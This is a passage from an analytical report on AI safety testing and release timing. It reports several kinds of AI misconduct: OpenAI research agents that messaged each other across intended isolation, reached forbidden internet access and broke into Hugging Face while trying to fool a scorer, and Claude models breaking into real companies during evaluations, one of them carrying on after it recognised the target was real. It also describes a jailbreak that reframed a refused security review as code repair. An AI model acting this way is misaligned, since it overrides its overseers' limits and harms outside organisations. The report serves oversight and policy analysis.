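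The comforting part of the result is harder to apply to AI. Someone who buys a word processor gets its benefits and suffers from its crashes. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to make a weapon, most of the victims will be people who never bought anything from the developer. The developer might face lawsuits and lose customers, but it would be unlikely to pay the full cost. In the invented example, a developer that expects to pay 11 for a missed fault would stop testing after 46 days. If the total cost to everyone is 1,001, the developer should test for 138 days.

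### Where the comparison with software fails

In the release model, repairs are permanent, but a blocked jailbreak may work again when reworded. If it does, it makes little sense to assume that testing gradually uses up a fixed number of faults, a. The cost c2 is also hard to estimate if the same weakness may need repeated repairs.

Repairs to a model can also introduce new faults. OpenAI meant its April 2025 update as an improvement, and each change in it had looked good when tested separately. Vadlamani and colleagues add that a developer has to correct a deployed system too quickly to retrain the whole model. The developer may have to settle for a filter or a new instruction, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before it restored the old version.

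The other difference is the size of the worst outcome. The formula minimises average cost, which is sensible for a browser with many faults of moderate severity. In the invented example, ten faults remain at release, and attackers have a one in seven chance of finding each one first. On average, they find one or two first, which a software company can usually survive. But if the chances are independent, there is a 79% chance that attackers find at least one first. If any of the ten could help someone kill thousands of people, those odds would be intolerable, even with a generous bounty and a low average cost.

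For that kind of danger, a falling rate of discoveries is a poor reason to stop testing, because the one fault that matters may be the hardest to find. A developer can get more useful evidence by testing how much a helpful-only version of the model would help an attacker. If that version gives real help, the developer needs stronger grounds for release than a few weeks without anyone breaking the safeguards.

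## What can be done about a fault found after release

The harm from a fault found after release depends largely on what the developer can still do about it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has several options, but most of them take something away from honest users.

### The options and what they cost

The mildest response is a repair. If the fault is in the software around the model, engineers can fix it like any other bug. Changing how the model behaves is harder. A new system prompt takes only hours, but further training takes longer and may introduce new faults. The developer can also go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began flattering its users. This isn't possible for a newly launched model, which has no previous version.

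Tightening a classifier is usually quick too. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the "safety margin". A minor jailbreak may get through part of the margin without reaching anything dangerous. A wider margin gives more protection but blocks more requests from honest users.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a block on almost all biology questions, which went to an older, weaker model instead. Two months later, Anthropic announced an update that cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Until then, people who wanted help understanding their lab results often got the weaker model. Anthropic defends the broad block on the grounds that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. After the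 update, professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

Developers can also restrict who uses a model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. These partners can use more of the model's hacking ability, but a small hospital or charity may never qualify. Restrictions fail if someone steals access. In April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to reach a restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

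Withdrawing the model stops both legitimate use and misuse of it. But attackers can switch to another company's model, and some are much easier to break. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes running the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could therefore have switched cheaply to a less protected model, though perhaps not one as good at hacking.

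The test used only known techniques, so it could not rule out a jailbreak that needed a new technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood the test, to help with cyberattacks.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

All these responses require control of the computers that run the model. People who download a model's weights run it on their own machines, where they can leave out the classifier, train away the refusals and ignore any corrected version. The developer has no account to suspend. It can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working.

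A corrected version can still protect honest users. Prompt injection, for example, harms the agent's own user, who has good reason to install a fix. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which such attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, said companies that host an open-weight model themselves want it to have reasonable protection built in. If Nvidia improves the model, those companies will probably switch to the new version, but someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old one.

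Serious testing of open-weight models for misuse has to come before release. A bounty on the classifier is of little use if anyone can delete the classifier. Testers need to find out what a capable person could do with the model after removing its safeguards, which OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss. If such a test reveals a serious danger, the only dependable remedy is to keep the weights private.

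Once a model's weights are public, the remaining defences are those that protect its potential targets. Software companies can look for the flaws that the model is able to find, then patch them. This takes a lot of work and helps only against hacking.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so all the options were available. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations attacked its safeguards. Anthropic also reported that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the testing took thousands of hours, including internal work, and nobody completed a universal jailbreak. But UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period, and Anthropic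 warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

Within days of the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken the safeguards and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers.

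A report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had far greater consequences. After Fable 5 refused to do a security review, the researchers presented the task as ordinary code repair. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

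Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned. Over about two weeks, the company worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

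The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says anything that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests are blocked, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra protection justifies the disruption.

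The 99% figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker could try a variation or keep repeating the original. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 70 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. However, dozens of blocked attempts would give Anthropic a good chance of noticing the account through its monitoring.

### Whether the response was justified

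David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's lead on AI, gave its account the day after the directive. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had broken the barrier between Fable 5 and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused.

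In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official similarly complained that Anthropic had not taken the request seriously enough, given the expectations set before the launch. Other sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take the model down within 90 minutes. Anthropic said in a statement that the government did not explain the security concern in its directive and had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

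Without a record of the calls, outsiders can't establish who refused what. The technical disagreement is easier to assess. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 and its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* notes that Kimi K2.7 is an open model and, like Anthropic, describes the jailbreak as minor at most.

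Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's bounties, read the Amazon paper because Anthropic asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested the models on published vulnerabilities and on flaws they had planted, then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. Such a script may try to trigger the bug to check that it is gone, which could explain why people disagree about whether it is a routine test or an exploit.

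Moussouris thought this finding should never have led to export controls. Defenders find, fix and test bugs every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove the model's ability to do this without making it worse at defence. Attackers could still use foreign or open-weight models that American export controls don't cover. CyberScoop reported that dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter calling for the model's return.

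Moussouris sells advice on managing vulnerabilities, and Anthropic chose to show her the paper, but she wasn't simply taking the company's side. After Fable 5 returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the new classifier interrupts the coding and debugging that defenders rely on, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

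The new classifier hinders defenders more on some tasks than on others. Opus 4.8, which takes over the blocked requests, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so for bugs that easy, the switch makes little difference to defenders or attackers. It hinders both much more when only a model like Mythos can find the vulnerability.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. A better classifier on Fable 5 did not address this suspicion, because a group with direct access to Mythos has no need to jailbreak the public model. CyberScoop reports that Senator Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Sacks denied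 any connection with the company's earlier disputes with the government.

On the public evidence, the finding did not justify cutting off every user. Anthropic could have started work on a tighter classifier while the government checked whether the technique revealed anything new. An immediate withdrawal would have been easier to defend if officials had evidence of an attack in progress or of a much more powerful jailbreak, but they published none.

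### Whether longer testing would have helped

The Amazon researchers' report on the technique reached the government within three days of the launch. Testers had already spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. More of the same testing might have found the technique, but a tester with the right idea could probably have found it in an afternoon.

A tester might also have found the fault before launch and seen no reason to report it. The testing had concentrated on universal jailbreaks, and this jailbreak gave access to a narrow kind of work that Anthropic considered unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic had never intended to block every search for vulnerabilities. To catch the problem, testers would have needed to give the model the same task twice, phrased once as a security review and once as a repair, and then decide whether the difference in its answers mattered. Anthropic and the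 government would also have had to agree on that decision.

The finding probably mattered little for the code Amazon used, because weaker models could do the same work. That comparison doesn't fully show what the technique could do on other software. To find out, testers would have to use it on software with vulnerabilities that only a model like Mythos can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities and the exploit in the report.

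UK AISI's unfinished work is a better argument for more time before release. Its testers had begun to make progress towards a universal jailbreak, which could have been much more dangerous than Amazon's narrow one. A few more weeks might have shown whether they could complete it. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 as of 30 June. FAR.AI's search in July didn't find one either, but by then the model had the new classifier.

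### How to rate a jailbreak

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do as much | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
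| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

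The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Reviewers can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

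Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered it before any other tool could, attackers would have gained a large advantage. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

That is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but if another company releases an open-weight model with the same hacking ability, the jailbreak's score falls even though attackers are no weaker. Developers could then justify a series of small increases in risk by pointing to each other's models. A low score means only that blocking this jailbreak would achieve little, and the ability itself may still be dangerous.

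By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0, because existing models could do the same work. If the finding had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, as the administration's side suggested, the capability gain would have been very high. The scale would have given both sides a question they could test, though it would not have settled the argument by itself. An independent body such as CAISI could have run the comparison with existing models.

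Developers and governments need to agree on severity thresholds before anyone reports a fault, because afterwards each side has a stake in the rating. The developer may have to withdraw its product if the rating is high, while officials who accept a low rating may be blamed for a later attack. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, since every company's safeguards are vulnerable to them. A threshold could prevent that while committing a developer to act on a more serious jailbreak. For each severity level, an agreement would need to specify who checks the rating, how long the developer has to respond, and when it must restrict or withdraw the model.

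Anthropic has made only some of these commitments. It promised to tell the government about "significant" jailbreaks and to start work on the most severe ones as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, when it is too late to prevent most of the harm. Anthropic gave no response times for less severe cases, which will probably be much more common.

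In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member, released version 1.0 of a jailbreak scale very similar to Anthropic's draft. It scores capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three each. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. Both scales give the most weight to capability gain and measure it against the tools available at the time. The Forum warns that developers should not ignore a jailbreak just because it scores zero.

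The Forum's scale covers only jailbreaks for hacking. Kumari writes in *Explained* that it is meant to help organisations decide which weaknesses to fix first. Such a ranking is useful, but it doesn't determine when a government should order a model's withdrawal. In early December 2026 the Forum was still advising people not to rely on the scale, and it was accepting comments until 21 December.

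## Whether public release is the right deadline

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while it is still inside the company that built it. Most products are different. An unsafe car, for example, is dangerous mainly once people drive it, so manufacturers crash-test a new design before they sell it. Testing a model just before release works best if the model can also do little harm until the public gets it.

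### Harm without a release

Theft is the simplest case. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and the theft may happen months before any audit. METR points out that this danger is also the hardest to undo. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it offline and can tell its staff to stop using it, but someone can still steal the weights as long as they exist.

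Employees could also misuse an unreleased model, and outsiders might not know it existed. The model itself might act against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company. This could happen during training, before there is a finished model to audit.

METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before staff began using a model widely, and to forecast the next model's abilities before training it. It also asked for better security for model weights, monitoring of internal use, and stronger whistleblower protections. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take precautions from the start, and METR thought AI developers should too.

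METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, since it can prevent cybercrime by customers and stop knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading. But METR thought that companies and evaluators, itself included, had focused too much on such testing. The argument's main weakness at the time was that METR gave no example of an unreleased model causing this kind of harm, though there were examples by the summer of 2026.

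### Models that reached real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, with fewer safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not intend to release.

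| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opens an incident after an outage, but its leaders don't recognise what the agents have been doing |
| 8 July | With hacking tests running again, agents re-establish contact |
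| 11 July | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. The agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

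A rule requiring an audit before public release would never have applied to the main model. An audit before internal use might have helped, but OpenAI already had a warning in late May and failed to get it to the right people. It also had software that monitors models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim benefits from hindsight, but it suggests constant monitoring would have been more useful here than an audit on any particular date.

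OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

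OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The runs used a test environment built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

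In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems before it was removed about an hour later. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

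The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is only partly convincing, because Opus 4.7, in all four of its runs, eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and later retreated from it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

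Both companies tested their models without the full safeguards of a public product. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. So the models were probably more dangerous to outsiders during testing than they would have been in public use, at least for this kind of behaviour. More testing before release could therefore add to the danger if the tests aren't properly contained. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a similar problem in a UK AISI test, in which the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

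### Reporting every quarter instead

Tying safety requirements to a release can also lower the quality of the work. Companies are usually in a great hurry to launch, so if a task could block the launch, staff will finish it on time even if they have to do it badly. The rush also takes up time that safety researchers could have used for more useful work.

A release deadline can also mislead people about when a model becomes dangerous. If every important check happens before launch, a company may treat the model as harmless until then, even if its staff would deny believing this. A model that the company never releases may never undergo those checks.

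One alternative is to require a report every quarter, whether or not the company has released anything. A milder version would require one within a month or so after each release. Either could include a rule requiring a report on any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the company's public ones and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. To limit the burden on companies, this last rule could cover only models above a certain capability level and allow a few months' delay so that companies don't have to reveal a forthcoming product.

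Requiring a report before internal use begins would create another rushed deadline. That deadline would be hard to define, because staff may start using a model while its training continues. Companies would also resist publishing details of a product they hadn't announced.

Under quarterly reporting, staff will use some models before anyone has reported on them. Results for the last model serve as evidence about the next one, which is reasonable if progress is fairly slow and steady and the company's safeguards are strong enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of building over the next several months, ideally six.

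Anthropic's recent progress would strain a buffer of that size. Its August 2026 risk report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. With a one-month lag and quarterly reports, readers would rely on information up to four months old. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* cites METR's November estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

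At 1.9 times the old pace, four months bring as much progress as 7.6 months did before. A company's six-month buffer based on the old pace would last just over three months. Even at the low end of METR's interval, the buffer would be gone by the time the next report appeared. Anthropic's policy allows up to six months between reports, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. With the same lag, that would mean over 13 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

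Benchmark scores don't measure danger directly, so these calculations are rough. But new models have also been arriving quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The August report disclosed the first, Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release. The report came too early to cover the other two. Requiring a report after a set jump in capability would probably work better than requiring one after a set number of months, provided outsiders could check the company's measurements.

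### The case against delaying release

Quarterly reporting would leave companies free to choose their release dates. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about June 2026, makes the more radical argument that holding a model back for safety may do more harm than good if the company keeps using it, because the gap between the AI available to the company and to everyone else will grow.

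The essay's main concern is a model that does AI research. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to build its successor. If the first model has aims that nobody intended, it may pass them on. By the time the successor is ready for pre-release testing, it may be able to hide its aims, win the political argument over its own release, or escape. Competition may also make the company unwilling to stop. It is therefore better to step in before the company hands its research over to the first model.

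Meanwhile, the public and most of the government would see only an older model and might not realise how far AI had advanced. A small group would have the most powerful system to itself, while outside safety researchers and people defending computer networks would have to work with weaker tools. The essay's author thinks that giving the model to a few selected partners misses most of the benefits of public release.

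The author tentatively concludes that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For a model close to automating AI research, the best policy would be to release it publicly before using it for that research. Heavy requirements at release could instead give a company a reason to keep its best models to itself.

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term. It considers the effect unclear over roughly one to five years, and thinks delay is likely, though not certain, to make misuse worse in the long run because society will have had less practice with capable models. The author considered the risk of catastrophe from models at the level of Claude Mythos quite low and would have released Mythos soon after its training. Amodei, in a reply quoted by thezvi, says the months in which only selected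 partners had Mythos gave many companies time to secure their systems. Amodei has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fits the essay's concession.

Early release has another drawback, which the author thinks may be the largest. Rival companies can use the model to speed up their own AI research, or train their models on its answers. A policy meant to keep the public up to date could then make AI progress faster for everyone.

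The argument is strongest when a delay affects only the public. But a company that can't sell a model loses income it could have spent on the next one, and the essay concedes that delaying release may be a step towards delaying internal use. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident also shows that a company can slow its training as well as its launches. Faster release also wouldn't always close the gap. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and OpenAI's research model was never meant for the public, so ending safety delays wouldn't have made either available.

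### Misuse and misaligned behaviour need different deadlines

For misuse by the public, release is still the right deadline. Before release, the people who could misuse a model are mainly employees, contractors, invited testers and thieves. Afterward, millions more people may be able to. Quarterly reporting is a poor substitute because a company could publish its report on 1 October, release a model with a dangerous new biological ability the next day, and not have to report publicly again until January.

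Misuse by insiders is a separate risk. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A bounty on the public product would probably have missed this gap, since that product had the classifiers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report, which is a good argument for reports that cover the whole company and not only its latest launch. But the disclosure came about four months after the gap closed, so it offered no protection while the gap was open.

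A release date can also give outsiders leverage. The company wants to launch, so anyone who can delay the launch can demand better tests or a repair. A company that publishes a weak quarterly report on time isn't waiting for anything that outsiders could withhold. A legislature could punish companies for inadequate reports, but officials would first have to prove that a report was inadequate, which is harder than refusing permission to launch until they are satisfied.

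Most evaluators can't delay a release, though. Apollo's missing assessment did not delay Opus 4.6, and SecureBio had to cut back its work on Astra. A launch date puts evaluators in that position under pressure but gives them very little leverage. The argument is much stronger for a government that can delay a release.

A release deadline comes too late for misaligned behaviour, because a model may start acting inside the company's systems during training, as OpenAI's did in May. Quarterly reports can cover a model at that stage, but they are too infrequent to manage the danger. The agents went from re-establishing contact to breaking into Hugging Face in about three days. The company needs continuous monitoring and staff with the authority to stop a run.

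Outsiders can test that monitoring without waiting for a launch. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. An auditor could also check who receives a warning and whether that person can act on it, since OpenAI's response failed at that step in late May.

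Releasing a model sooner might expose some misaligned behaviour, because customers will try things that testers didn't. But few customers give a model access to an AI company's research systems or ask it to train its successor, so a model could behave well for millions of customers and still sabotage the company's research.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic already publishes risk reports separately from its system cards, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the first, a pilot in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage and that this would also hold for future models within certain limits. The case for a safety buffer uses the same reasoning.

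In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had the full text, including passages removed from the public version, as well as a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed with Anthropic about how much the company's alignment tests could detect, because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

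METR said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. This supports the claim that people learn something about a model from its release, and it also means that METR could not have been as confident on release day. A lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it appears. That summer, Anthropic found break-ins from April that the victims it reached had not noticed. The break-ins involved other Claude models in tests, but they show how long such behaviour can go undetected.

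METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

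METR's November study strengthens the objection about partial automation, because humans were still directing the research that AI had accelerated.

Both reviews led Anthropic to prepare changes to its reports, and METR then reviewed each revised text. METR advised people to read the original reviews, which assess the reports as it first received them. The reviews had no effect on whether Opus 4.6 was released to the public. The model had been on sale for five weeks when METR published the first review and for three months when it published the second.

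In the August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that section in October. It questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

On 5 November METR published both its review of the section on automated research and its longer study of Anthropic. For the study, Anthropic provided internal data over about 11 weeks, as well as staff interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

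Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the company's heavy redactions made them harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. The second reason is serious, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was studying, but readers cannot test it without seeing what Anthropic removed.

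Eleven weeks is far longer than METR usually gets to evaluate a model before its launch. The Hugging Face investigators also benefited from having no launch date to meet. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site, but it invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total.

Wijk and colleagues still depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which left out the first signs in May, and its response to the incident was also outside their remit. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. They stand by those conclusions but acknowledge that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about what to write.

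## How laws and public commitments set the timing

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that outside evaluators get so little time before a release because AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no such laws existed. There are voluntary agreements, disclosure laws and a European code of practice, and different events trigger the duties in each.

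| Regime | Before release | After release | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024 and 2026) | Companies give access to major new models | Access continues | CAISI | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers may give access for up to 30 days before a limited preview | No testing | National security agencies | The developer, though the government has used other powers |
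| White House accord (September 2026) | No duty tied to release | No duty tied to release; auditors check a company's controls | An auditor the company hires | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers evaluate the model and report to regulators, usually by launch | Monitoring, outside access, updated reports and incident reports | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The developer; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
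| California's SB 53 | Developers publish a safety framework and a report on each model | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The law requires no outside tester | The developer; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports, with a shorter deadline | The law requires no outside tester | The developer; the state can seek fines |

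### Government testing in the United States

The oldest of these arrangements dates from August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the institute's parent agency, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would have access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

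In May 2026 CAISI reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Those companies may supply versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

President Trump added a separate review on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning its hacking ability passes a classified threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together,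 partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

The 30 days therefore end when a limited preview begins, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order does not set a length for the preview or provide for testing after public release. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days, which is roughly what the EU's code suggests for most evaluations. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part.

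The review also covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone grow a dangerous virus would not be covered, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

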